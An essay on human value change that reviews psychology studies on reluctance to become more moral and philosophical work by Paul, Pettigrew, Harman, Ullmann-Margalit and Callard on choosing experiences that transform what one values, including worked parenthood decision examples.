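People tend to think well of their own morals. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* cites a study in which 187,957 people in 11 European countries thought words like "faithful" and "honest" described them better than words like "clever" and "wise." Someone who thinks she is already honest has little reason to try to become more honest.

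This can't be the whole explanation, because Sun and Goodwin found less desire for moral change even after accounting for people's current trait levels. A student who rates both her honesty and her productiveness at 3 out of 5 will probably be keener to become more productive than more honest. In *Motivations for taking the moral high ground*, an interview with Washington University in St. Louis, Sun says that very introverted people usually want to become more comfortable around other people, but that people who admit they aren't especially honest or compassionate don't feel that pressure to improve.

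The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *I'm Morally Good Enough Already, Thanks!* (2019), takes these results as support for his view that most people aim for moral mediocrity. He also points out that students' ratings of their general morality correlated only weakly with ratings from people who knew them (0.15 and 0.10 in the two samples), while the correlation for most non-moral traits was between 0.5 and 0.7. This may exaggerate the mismatch, since friends gave nearly everyone a high score, and so little variation weakens correlations. But a student who wrongly thinks she is honest is unlikely to learn otherwise from friends who rate nearly everyone highly.

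People may also avoid considering whether to change. Leach and Iyer (2024) argue in *Moral Improvement of Self, Social Relations, and Society* that the wish to think well of oneself can overpower the wish to improve, because wanting to be better means admitting that one falls short. A student could resist that admission without objecting to the change itself.

### What people expect to gain

Sun and the marketing researcher Jonathan Berman tested several explanations in *What's in It for Me?* (2025), which reports four studies with 966 participants in Britain. People might see fewer faults in their morals than in their other traits, or expect less benefit from fixing them. They might think moral traits are harder to change. Or they might see these traits as so central that changing them would change everything else about a person, which could put them off. (It could also attract them, if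 they hoped that one improvement would bring others.)

London Business School's *What's in it for me? Why people don't do the right thing* reports that participants imagined changing one trait enough to notice it in daily life, then judged how this would affect their other traits and their well-being. The first experiment's definition of morality mentioned self-sacrifice, which may have made moral improvement sound burdensome, so Sun and Berman left self-sacrifice out of the definition in the next experiment.

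The results favoured the first two explanations. Participants saw fewer faults in their morals, and they expected other improvements to benefit them more. They thought becoming more moral would make them better off, but becoming more intelligent or efficient would do more to help them achieve their goals, and becoming less anxious or more sociable would do more for their happiness. *What's In It for Me?* rules out difficulty and centrality as explanations.

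Leach and Iyer say that people tend to see morality as fixed, and Molouki and Bartels (2017) found that people consider moral features less changeable than memories or preferences. But their participants thought the same of personality features. If honesty and sociability seem equally hard to change, difficulty can't explain why people would rather work on being sociable.

Gander and Wagner's participants were also less eager to increase the more moral character strengths, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers controlled for each strength's link to well-being. The researchers also had 1,018 participants each choose one strength to work on for eight weeks from the five they most wanted to increase. Self-regulation was the most popular choice (16%), followed by zest (14%) and hope (12%). Just 3% chose honesty, 1% kindness and under 1% fairness, compared with about 4% for each strength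 if the choices had been evenly spread. However, these participants had signed up for a programme that promised to increase their well-being, so they were probably more interested in happiness than most people.

### Moral traits and personal identity

Sun and Berman's test of centrality doesn't rule out that a person might think becoming kinder would have little effect on her other traits and still feel that it would make her someone else.

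Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, found that people tie identity closely to morality. In one of their five studies, 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who has a partial brain transplant after a car crash. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The average was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. In another study, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes had altered the friend's true self, from 0% to 100%. Moral changes averaged 62%, personality changes 45% and changes in preferences 31%. Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, successfully replicated the research.

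Starmans and Bloom objected in 2018 that such studies confuse identity with similarity, according to *The Moral Self and Moral Duties*. Someone who says that Jim is "not the same person" may only mean that he is very different. This objection may not matter much to whether people guard their values, since people can dread becoming very different even if they would still exist. A more serious limitation is that the participants were judging other people. Strohminger and Nichols themselves suggest that someone who lost her memories might feel the loss more keenly than her friends would.

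Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, found that young, healthy people were much more reluctant to take a drug that improved a trait they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than one that improved a less fundamental trait, such as concentration. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) ranks the study's 19 traits, with kindness and empathy as the most fundamental and reflexes as the least. The participants' most common worry was that they would no longer be authentic.

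This reluctance may not be guarding, because people can see a trait as part of who they are and still want to change it. The list also ranks mood, relaxation and social comfort as fairly fundamental, yet Sun and Goodwin's students were eager to be less depressed, less anxious and more sociable. Riis and colleagues' participants may have disliked the drug more than the change. Few of them wanted to enhance their self-control, as the blog Overcoming Bias notes, yet self-regulation was the strength that Gander and Wagner's participants most often chose to train. Riis and colleagues also found that the extra reluctance about fundamental traits disappeared when an advertisement presented the drug as enabling people to be themselves rather than enhancing them. A slogan would probably not have swayed people determined to keep a trait exactly as it was, unless they took it to mean that the drug would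 leave the trait alone.

### Change for the better

The slogan may have worked because people tend to see a good change as bringing out what was already there. In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described people who had changed, and found that participants were more likely to attribute good changes than bad ones to the person's "true self". Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated this with 803 Americans. On average, participants attributed 2.7 out of four good changes to the true self, and 2.1 out of four bad ones. The pattern had exceptions. For example, participants were more likely to attribute a boss's change to the true self when it was a change for the worse.

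People's values affect which changes they consider good. Liberals saw more of the true self in changes such as a sexist becoming egalitarian, and conservatives saw more of it in changes such as an atheist becoming religious.

In five studies, Molouki and Bartels asked people about their own futures. Molouki (2015) explained in a talk that people moved a slider between "I will really be myself" and "I will not at all be myself". Participants thought improving would disrupt their sense of being the same person less than getting worse or changing in an unspecified direction would. Getting worse seemed especially disruptive to people who had expected to improve, as most of the students who forecast their own values did.

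These findings seem to conflict with the study of the old friend, in which people judged that becoming generous altered his true self by 61%, almost as much as becoming cruel (71%). Perhaps people think that a friend who becomes generous has changed a great deal but is also more himself. In any case, concern about identity gives people only a weak reason to refuse moral improvement, and a much stronger reason to resist becoming morally worse.

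### People who want to be more moral

People readily name a moral improvement when researchers ask for one. Sun and colleagues, in *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* (2023), had 1,818 people describe one change that would make them more moral. They most often wanted to be more compassionate, and they talked more about doing good things than about giving up bad ones. The more they thought the change would improve their own well-being, the more motivated they were to make it. In one of the two studies, nearly half said they were most motivated to change for their own sake, and 16% for the sake of their immediate family. Participants expected becoming more honest to benefit themselves and others less than other improvements would.

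The question was worded as if there was something to improve. The answers therefore show only that people can think of moral changes they would like, and those changes may still rank near the bottom of their lists.

Some people also seem to get the change they want. Hannikainen, Hudson and colleagues (2020) measured people's empathy every week for 15 weeks. Most participants wanted to feel more concern for others and, especially, to get better at seeing things from other people's point of view. Those who wanted this tended to gain empathy faster than those who did not. The gains were probably small, since in *Change Goals Robustly Predict Trait Growth* (2020), people with a strong wish to become more agreeable gained only about 0.05 standard deviations more over 16 weeks than people with an average wish.

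The participants who became more empathetic also moved towards a moral outlook typical of liberals, which gives more weight to the welfare and rights of individuals. *Moral Migration* describes this shift as a consequence of the gain in empathy, although the researchers could not randomly assign people to want more empathy. If that is right, people who set out to change a trait also ended up with somewhat different values. Their stated wish for more empathy doesn't show whether they would have welcomed the new outlook.

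### Guarding, complacency or low priority?

Guarding a value means trying not to lose it, but nearly all of these studies asked whether people wanted *more* of a moral trait. By Bostrom's argument, an agent that cares about others has a reason to stop itself from caring less but no reason to avoid becoming more compassionate, and it should seek greater compassion if that would lead it to help more people. So the students' lack of interest in moral improvement is not goal preservation. Complacency explains part of it, but even people who admit to moral faults are not very keen to fix them, so the low priority people give to moral improvement must explain a good deal as well.

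The same people might still strongly resist getting worse. Berman thinks people consider it very bad to fall below a certain moral level but feel no obligation to rise above it. Researchers could test this by asking people a question Schwitzgebel suggests, whether they would agree to become less honest and less moral overall if it also made them more creative and less anxious.

An experiment could combine that question with two others. Participants would consider a safe, effortless way to become slightly more honest, some of them after learning that their friends think they are less honest than most people. Participants would also consider becoming slightly less honest in exchange for less anxiety. The table shows the expected answers from people with different attitudes.

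| Attitude | More honesty at no cost | The same offer after hearing friends' low ratings | Less honesty, but also less anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against any change | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Guards against loss | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Complacent | Sees no need | Accepts | May accept, thinking she has honesty to spare |
| Gives honesty low priority | Accepts, but would not pay much for it | Answers much as before | Accepts |

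Researchers would also have to offer people the chance to become less anxious but slightly less sociable, because someone who refuses both trades may just dislike tampering with her mind.

Schwitzgebel doubts that he would trust people's answers to his question, and few people would tell a researcher that they were willing to become less honest. Job choices might reveal more. Suppose law students learn that lawyers tend to become less honest at one firm and less sociable at another. A student who would want an extra $20,000 a year to join the first firm, but only $5,000 to join the second, is guarding her honesty, even if she has never thought of trying to become more honest.

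## Can it be rational to choose an experience that will change what one values?

A law student who turns down a firm because its lawyers tend to become less honest knows roughly how working there would change her, and she disapproves of that change. Deciding whether to have a child is harder, because someone who has never been a parent may not know what it is like, and becoming one may change the values she would use to judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make such choices rationally in the way they usually try to.

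### Paul's argument

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from the advice that prospective parents get. Guides suggest asking whether a baby would make a happy life happier, and whether they are ready to give up other plans. In effect, the guides recommend an informal version of decision theory. You list the possible outcomes of each option, give each outcome at least a rough value, multiply that value by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

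Paul thinks that a person without children can't put even a rough value on having a child. She compares such a person to Mary, a neuroscientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what red looks like only when she leaves. Until then she can't tell whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, so she can't put a value on leaving. In Paul's view, looking after a nephew teaches people how to hold a bottle, but not what it is like to have a child of their own.

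Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. A transformative experience does both. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) suggests that going to college, joining the military, becoming a lawyer and emigrating can be transformative.

The argument combines two problems that can arise separately: ignorance of what an experience is like, and change in one's values. A person who has never tasted Vegemite doesn't know how much she would like it, but tasting it is unlikely to change what she cares about. Changing values can cause trouble even for someone who knows exactly what he is choosing. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines that Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at ninety if he pays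 £50 now. Erik knows what roller coasters are like and loves them, but he expects to dislike them by then.

Paul objects to choosing whether to have children based on what one thinks parenthood would be like. On her view, a man who stays childless because he is sure he would hate being a father makes the same mistake as a woman who has a child because she is sure she would love being a mother. Paul does not conclude that having children is irrational. A couple who want an heir or more hands on the farm have a different kind of reason.

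### Can people estimate what parenthood would be like?

Paul objects to deciding whether to have a child solely on the basis of how other parents have fared. The studies she reviewed were mixed, but on balance they suggested that parents with children at home were less satisfied with their lives than other people. If prospective parents followed the averages, Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy, would have to stay childless. Paul finds this bizarre because she thinks people want to make such choices authentically, from their own point of view, and that Sally would be ignoring hers.

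Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies that Sally can treat how she would rate parenthood as an unknown fact and use other people's reports as evidence about it. Suppose a good survey finds that 70% of parents value parenthood highly. If Sally knows nothing else relevant, she can put the chance that she would value it highly at 70%. If she then learns that the surveyed parents differ from her in everything else they care about, she should abandon that figure. So she is using the survey to learn about herself, not just deferring to the majority.

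A person may not need to know what an experience is like to choose it rationally. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that partial resemblances to familiar experiences are often enough for a reasonable estimate. They also imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe it. It seems perfectly rational to look.

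Parenthood is less uniform than the box, so it matters which parents Sally resembles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes an objection of this kind by Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't say that her own chance is 50%. Sally may likewise belong to an unusual group without knowing it. But this seems a reason for her to be cautious about her estimate, not to abandon it.

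A meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, cited by Villiger (2024) in *Transformative Experience*, found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Uncertainty about parenthood may therefore be large but of the ordinary kind.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of what she calls revelation. A person can't know beforehand whether she will enjoy being a parent, but she can know whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become. If she does, she can rationally have a child even though it may turn out badly, and if she would rather not find out, she can rationally decline. Someone who has a child for this reason seeks a change in her values without wanting any particular new ones.

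Few philosophers have accepted this proposal. Villiger reports one objection based on Paul's own reasoning. Paul holds that the unknown experience of parenthood might be good or bad enough to outweigh known considerations, such as the wish for an heir, but then it might also outweigh the value of discovery. Revelation is also little help in choosing between two transformative options, such as having a child and joining a religious order, since either would lead to some discovery. Agnes Callard objects that Paul provides no way to rank one discovery above another. Callard instead sees becoming a parent as part of a longer effort to acquire new values.

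Having a baby out of curiosity also seems to show too little concern for the baby. Paul could answer that this is a moral objection, and that it applies equally to people who have children for their own happiness.

*Choosing to be changed* proposes that people decide based on their existing commitments instead. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is considering whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She can't imagine what it would be like, but she cares about helping people in need, and that gives her a good reason to go whatever the experience turns out to be. This deals with Julia's ignorance but not with the possibility that working in Syria will change her commitments, because it relies on the ones she has before she leaves.

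### Which values should decide?

Suppose the law student from earlier is now a lawyer in her thirties who knows what parenthood would be like for her and how it would change her. She now rates life as a parent at 4 out of 10 and life without children at 7, because she loves her work and her evenings with friends. If she had a child, she would come to rate life as a parent at 9, and if she didn't, she would still rate life without children at 7.

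The simplest answer is that only the lawyer's present values count, so she compares 4 with 7 and stays childless. As Villiger notes, this is how standard decision theory works, and it spares her from comparing her ratings with those of a person who doesn't exist yet. But under the same rule, it seems Erik should pay £50 for a trip he will hate, just because he would enjoy it now. A defender can reply that Erik already cares whether he will enjoy himself at ninety, so his present values count against the trip. By the same reasoning, the lawyer's 4 should already include any concern she has for her future contentment. If it is still only 4, she should stay childless on this view.

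Higher-order desires, or desires about what to value, can give someone a good reason to choose an experience that will change their values, but they don't settle the lawyer's choice. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness and sees no point in joking, but wishes he cared about seriousness a little less. His friend Gail has the balance right, and spending time with her would probably make him more like her, so his wish gives him a good reason to see more of her. The lawyer has no such wish. She values her friendships and is glad that she does, but as a parent she would be glad to put her family first. Because the experience would change her higher-order desires too, her present and future ones would conflict just as her other values do. Third-order desires don't help if those would also change.

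Pettigrew, who has struggled for more than ten years over whether to adopt a child, proposes a compromise between a person's selves at different times. Each self rates the outcome by its own values, and the person choosing takes a weighted average of the ratings. In full, the value of an outcome is

β₁*u*₁ + β₂*u*₂ + … + βₙ*u*ₙ,

where *u*₁ is how good the outcome is by the values she has at the first moment of her life, β₁ is the weight she gives to those values, and so on for every later moment.

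The lawyer's case is simpler if we leave out her past and treat her future as a single self. If her present self has weight *w*, her future self has weight 1 − *w*. Parenthood then scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), which simplifies to 9 − 5*w*. Both selves rate childlessness at 7, so it scores 7 whatever the weights. Parenthood scores higher when 9 − 5*w* is greater than 7, that is, when *w* is below 0.4.

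| Weight on her present self | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only present values count) | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 7 |
| 0 (only future values count) | 9 | 7 |

Bringing back some uncertainty makes the result less favourable to parenthood. Suppose she has a 70% chance of coming to rate life as a parent at 9 and a 30% chance of coming to rate it at 3. Her expected future rating is then 7.2 instead of 9, and parenthood is the better choice only if her present self has a weight below about 0.06.

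The values a person used to hold can also count. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but has since lost all interest in music. She receives two offers on the same day, one to join a band and one to study physics. Few people would tell her to join the band for the sake of her younger self. But Pettigrew argues in his book that people should give some weight to their past values when they benefit from sacrifices their past selves made.

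The weighted average assumes that the lawyer's values would change. But her rating might rise from 4 to 9 because she had been wrong about parenthood. In that case the 9 is better informed, and her earlier guess deserves no weight. Parents may find it hard to tell whether their values changed or they learned something, so they may not know whether averaging applies.

### Are the ratings on the same scale?

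Averaging the ratings makes sense only if a point means the same to each self. In the standard theory, a person's preferences don't fix the zero or the unit of her scale, so doubling all of the future parent's ratings would describe her preferences equally well. Suppose parents use the top of the scale more freely, so that the future parent's 9 expresses no more enthusiasm than the present self's 7. Parenthood then scores 7 − 3*w* and can never score higher than childlessness.

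Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that it is hard to compare how much things matter to a person's different selves. Pettigrew tries to solve the problem by fitting the selves' scales of value to one another. Nobody has shown conclusively how to do this, but without such comparisons nobody could explain how future preferences matter at all. People do make rough comparisons. A father can say that his child's illness matters more to him now than a place in the school team did when he was fifteen.

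Paul's deeper objection is that Pettigrew's method treats a person's future selves like other people. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, similarly describes the method as treating the decision as a social dilemma. When the lawyer asks what to do with her life, she may not think of her present self as one of several people making the decision.

### How much should each self count?

Even with a common scale, the lawyer still has to choose how much weight to give her present and future values. If every remaining year of her life counted equally and she expected to live another fifty, her present self would get about 2% of the weight, and her future values would decide nearly everything. One unwelcome result is that Gandhi would have to take the pill that makes people want to kill, provided it also made him enjoy his new life enough. In a less extreme case, Pettigrew's Aneri is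 choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She expects police work to make her value conformity more, after which the job would suit her very slightly better than conservation suits her now. It seems odd that she should give up her present values for so small an improvement.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves whose values, memories and so on are closer to those of the present self. This keeps Aneri from dropping her values whenever others would be easier to satisfy. It would also justify Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, who fears that his inheritance will end his socialist ideals, in discounting what his older self wants. But Pettigrew had earlier worried that such weights could make people chauvinistic about their present values. The lawyer would discount her future self as a parent because parenthood had changed her. He wrote that "something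 has gone wrong" if someone refuses to adopt a child for that reason.

Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that Pettigrew's theory puts almost no rational limits on the weights people give to their values at different times, other than that the weights sum to one. In one example, Fernando wants to commit part of his pension to charity now, though he knows that once he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money, because he is closer to his present self than to his retired self. But suppose Fernanda wants the portraits now and knows that she will later prefer charity. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her later values more weight because they are morally better.

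The theory can accommodate that, but then the answer comes from moral judgement and the formula is only a way of expressing it. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory can offer much more practical guidance. The formula can still help people find out what they disagree about. Two people who agree on all of the lawyer's ratings can see that they differ over whether her present self should count for more or less than 0.4.

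### "I'll be glad I did it"

Parents often tell people who are hesitating to have children that they won't regret it. Elizabeth Harman examined this reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), using the example of a young woman deciding whether to become pregnant. If she has a baby now, she will love that child and be glad she had it. Harman argues that this gladness may be entirely reasonable without showing that she should have the baby now instead of waiting.

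In Pettigrew's version of the example, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and would not swap it for the healthier one she might have had, but she would be just as attached to a child she had after waiting. Since she would be glad of the child she had either way, that gladness gives her no reason to prefer either option, while her present concern for her child's health gives her a strong reason to wait.

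The lawyer should be equally careful. As a parent she would be glad she had a child, but without one she would be content with her decision too. Her future attitudes can help her decide only if she compares how strong they would be in each possible future. Some people can expect to regret whatever they choose. Pettigrew's Cheragh could write a novel that meets her present standards, but writing it would raise those standards and make her wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

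### Decisions too big for decision theory

Before Paul, Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that decision theory applies to choices like these. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared it to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not at subatomic or cosmic scales. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates her idea of a small decision with a shopper who just picks one of several identical boxes of corn flakes, because deliberating would be pointless. Decision theory suits medium-sized decisions, in which people weigh options that differ. A big decision transforms the person who makes it and can't be undone. That person might choose one way based on their old preferences and the opposite way based on their new ones, and they have no neutral set of preferences to settle the matter.

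Ullmann-Margalit thought people could still make big decisions reasonably, if not rationally, by making the change more gradual and easier to reverse. A couple can live together before they marry, and a law student worried about corporate work can try a summer internship. This is sensible advice for anyone who wants to keep their present values under review, since they can check after each step whether they like how they are changing. But a gradual change is also easier to miss, as the German peace activists' slow move towards conservation suggests. The advice also doesn't help with decisions that can't be tried out first, such as having a child.

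### Do parents' values really change?

Paul and Pettigrew both assume that parenthood often changes what people care about. Studies that question people more than once give this some support, but the average changes seem smaller than the philosophical examples suggest. In *Value change in men and women entering parenthood* (2018), Lönnqvist and colleagues found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values, which include security and tradition. In *Value Change and Well-Being During Pregnancy and Postpartum, In First-Time Mothers* (2016), McHugh found that some values became more important after the birth and others less so, though the overall structure of the women's values stayed the same.

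McHugh found that new mothers reported being less able to live by their values than they had been during pregnancy, and that this was linked to their well-being. The lawyer's example assumes that a parent's new values will suit her new life, but that may take longer than the first months, if it happens at all.

*An exploratory analysis of changes in work values among nurses* compared 199 nurses' work values before their first pregnancy with their values at the time of the survey. Of four kinds of work value, only prestige became less important on average, by a small 0.22 standard deviations. Individual changes partly cancelled out in that average, since 74 nurses came to care less about prestige, 40 came to care more and 85 did not change. The earlier scores appear to be recollections, which tend to understate change, so the true changes may have been larger.

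Some apparent effects of parenthood are differences that already existed between people who become parents and those who don't. Ellwood (2021), in *Mothers are less likely to endorse status-related life goals*, reports on a long-term study by Caroline Wehner and her team. People's life goals stayed fairly stable when they became parents, but women who later had children already cared less about status. Tartakovsky and Mizrahi (2025), in *The motivational foundations of childbearing*, surveyed 1,122 childless Israelis aged 18 to 35 and found that those who felt more positive about having children valued tradition and caring for others more, and independence less. People may therefore tend to choose parenthood when it already suits their values, as police recruits do with police work.

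Changes in values can also fade. *From parenthood to planet care*, a study of German parents, found that concern about the environment and the climate fell slightly after a birth, but later rose to slightly above its earlier level.

These findings don't refute Paul, because a general questionnaire could miss the change she has in mind. A woman who has always rated the welfare of people close to her as supremely important can't rate it higher after she has a baby, even if she now cares about the baby more than anything else. Her preferences between ways of living have changed a great deal, but perhaps only because an old value now applies to a new person. If that happens to the lawyer, her wish to keep her values gives her little reason to avoid having a child. She would have more reason to worry if she expected to stop caring about her clients.

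### Does reason require people to guard their values?

Bostrom's argument for goal preservation relies on the view that only present values count. On this view, the lawyer gives her present self a weight of 1, so she always has some reason to prevent a change that would lead her to act against her present values.

None of the other theories always requires people to guard their current values. If the choice should depend on higher-order desires, Giang should welcome a change that the lawyer should refuse. Paul thinks either choice can be rational, depending on whether people want to find out who they would become, and Ullmann-Margalit thinks rationality doesn't settle such decisions. Under Pettigrew's formula, the lawyer may count only her present values, but she may also give them a weight of 0.3 and have the child.

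## How can someone work towards a value they do not yet hold?

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes how people can acquire a value gradually, through months or years of work. The lawyer who wonders whether to have a child, by contrast, seems to face one big decision between her old values and new ones. Callard's main example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. The student arranges to meet a friend at the symphony so that she won't go to the cinema instead, and then pinches herself to stay awake.

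In an interview that Leiter Reports (2018) quoted, Callard explained why it is puzzling that a student would take a class to learn to value music. If she already saw the music's value, she wouldn't need the class, and if she doesn't see it, she seems to have no reason to take the class. By this reasoning, nobody would ever have a reason to try to care about something new.

Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, names Callard's student Jane and compares her with Brad, who only wants a good grade. Brad's case isn't puzzling, because he would be happy to get an A without learning to appreciate anything. Jane wants good grades too, but she would reject any way of getting them that didn't also help her appreciate music. Yet if someone asks her what she expects to get out of the class, she can't give an answer that satisfies her.

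### What counts as aspiration

Callard defines aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new. She is interested in aspirants who know that they only partly understand the value they are trying to acquire.

Aspiration differs from ambition. In *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, another chapter of her book, Callard describes ambitious people as making large changes in the world without learning why they are doing so. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, gives the example of someone who studies wine to climb socially. He may need a teacher to tell him what he is tasting, but he knows what he wants the knowledge for. Jane needs help to understand the goal itself, and she can't leave that understanding to her teacher the way a patient can leave medicine to a doctor.

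People can also change what they like to satisfy a desire they already have. Someone who joins a gym to protect her health may come to enjoy exercise, but she valued her health all along. Callard calls this self-cultivation. Most people who want to be calmer or more sociable seem to be doing something similar, like the legal-aid lawyer who took up running to steady her nerves in court. Even a dramatic change of career may involve no aspiration. Callard discusses an investment banker who left Wall Street for clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since his teens, so he needed courage but had little to learn about what he wanted.

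Aspiration is also a gradual process rather than a single decision to be changed. Unlike someone who takes a pill to alter her desires, Jane has to keep working, and her idea of what she is working for changes as she goes. She had already begun this process when she signed up for the class. Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, explains that Callard sees parenthood the same way. Long before people decide to have a child, they may spend time with other people's children and imagine having their own.

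### The problem of self-creation

Callard adapts an argument by the philosopher Galen Strawson that seems to prove nobody can do what Jane is trying to do. Either Jane's love of music will follow from values she already has, or it will not.

If a new value follows from one a person already holds, she has acquired nothing fundamentally new. For example, if Jane values being cultured and works out that a cultured person would love Mozart, she has only drawn a conclusion from her old value. We could ask how she came to value being cultured, but the same problem would arise, and if we keep going back we reach a small child who was in no position to create her own values.

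If Jane's love of music doesn't follow from her earlier values, then nothing in those values explains why she came to love music and not stamp collecting. The change is no more her own doing than if it had come from a whim or a blow to the head.

Settling a conflict between two existing attitudes doesn't explain how someone comes to hold a new value. If Jane used to hate Mozart and overcame her hatred in order to be cultured, she could have given up on being cultured instead. Either she already cared more about being cultured than about avoiding Mozart, in which case she acted on an old value, or she had no such preference and the outcome was arbitrary. Approving of a new value isn't enough to acquire it, either. A feminist may conclude that, given her principles, she ought to care about political activism, and still feel indifferent to it.

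Callard answers that both halves of the dilemma assume that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one. The philosopher Joseph Raz, for example, compares taking on a goal to making a promise, which gives one's later self a reason to keep it. That makes sense for a man who resolves to quit smoking, because he is thinking more clearly now than he will be when he craves a cigarette. But Jane knows less about music now than she will later. Callard therefore argues that the later Jane, who loves music, sets the standard, and the present Jane tries to live up to it. The change isn't arbitrary, because her growing understanding of the person she is trying to become guides her. The value is still new, because she didn't derive it from her old ones.

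Jane's present hunches and desires cause her to go to the concert, and her later appreciation is the standard for judging those hunches, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. Similarly, a beginner in French makes mistakes by a standard she can't yet apply.

But the beginner judges her French against correct French, not against the French she will speak later. Callard considers a parallel objection, that the value of music could guide Jane without help from her later self. She replies that when Jane pinches herself to stay awake, this is a sign that Jane doesn't appreciate music. The pinching counts as a response to the value of music only because Jane does it in order to listen one day without pinching. This is true, but buying a train ticket also makes sense only as a step towards a journey, and we don't usually conclude that the traveller's later self has authority over her.

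The later self's approval can't be enough to justify a change. If Gandhi took the pill that would make him want to kill people, he would afterwards approve of having taken it. Callard can exclude this case because she thinks people can aspire only to something of real value. A would-be gangster, she says, can be ambitious but can't aspire, because there is nothing of value for him to learn to appreciate. But then the justification depends on whether the goal is worth having, and the later self's approval matters mainly because she is better placed to judge that.

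Thomason worries that this restriction makes aspiration too moral. Her example is Lemmy Kilmister, who said that his band Motörhead would be the dirtiest rock 'n' roll band in the world. She imagines the band turning up their amplifiers and practising until they could play faster. This looks like aspiration, even though it is hard to say what is good about being the dirtiest.

### Proleptic reasons

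Callard calls Jane's reason *proleptic*, meaning that a person acts on it while knowing that her grasp of it is incomplete. It has two "faces". The near one appeals to Jane as she is now, and includes the grade, her teacher's approval and the chocolate she promises herself for listening a bit longer. The far one is the worth of the music, which she will see fully only if she succeeds. Callard insists that these make up one reason. If Jane already fully appreciated music and separately wanted a good grade, it would be odd for her to take a class on how to appreciate music.

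Proleptic reasons conflict with a popular view called internalism, which holds that all of a person's reasons to act depend on what she already wants. The debate goes back to Bernard Williams's "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), which Finlay (2009) ranks among the most influential papers in ethics. Internalists allow for reasons beyond a person's immediate urges, since they think she has a reason to do whatever she would arrive at by reasoning from her present desires, correcting her mistakes and using her imagination.

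In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard (2016) argues that no such process would lead to Jane's reason, because learning to value something isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has. Jane's weak liking for music gives her a reason to listen to the few pieces she enjoys, but not to strengthen that liking. She also can't grasp the full worth of music by imagining it, since someone who could wouldn't need the class.

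Callard supports this with the example of two women, Anne and Sue, who enjoy music equally. Sue is satisfied with that and Anne aspires to more, so only Anne has a reason to take the class. Their equal enjoyment of music can't explain this difference.

If Callard is right, a person can have a good reason to acquire a value even though her present values don't support it. That would count against the view that only present values matter in a choice that will change them.

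### Can ordinary desires explain the music student?

Wolfson replies that Anne and Sue already differ in what they want. Anne is dissatisfied with how much she likes music, and an internalist can count that dissatisfaction among her present motives. He describes two forms the dissatisfaction might take.

Anne may be curious, perhaps because she once heard a piece that baffled and intrigued her, or because she noticed that her friends get more out of concerts than she does. She can then explain that she is taking the class to find out what they hear.

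Or Anne may believe that music is worth loving and be ashamed that she doesn't love it, so she wants to want it more. This is a higher-order desire of the kind Frankfurt described, and she already has it. Callard says that such desires rest on Anne's appreciation of music, which is still too weak to support them. Wolfson answers that a person can be strongly dissatisfied with herself even when her interest in music is slight.

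We could tell these two women apart by offering them a pill that would stop them feeling inadequate about music without making them like it more. The curious woman would still want to take the class. The other might take the pill and drop the class, in which case she mostly wanted relief.

Katsafanas explains a change of his own without proleptic reasons. He used to hate running but wanted to enjoy it, because he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier and he found new things to like, such as his control over his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He had enough reason to run at each stage, though the reasons changed. He grants Callard that a single desire may not explain why someone would try to strengthen it, but he doubts that anyone acts on only one desire.

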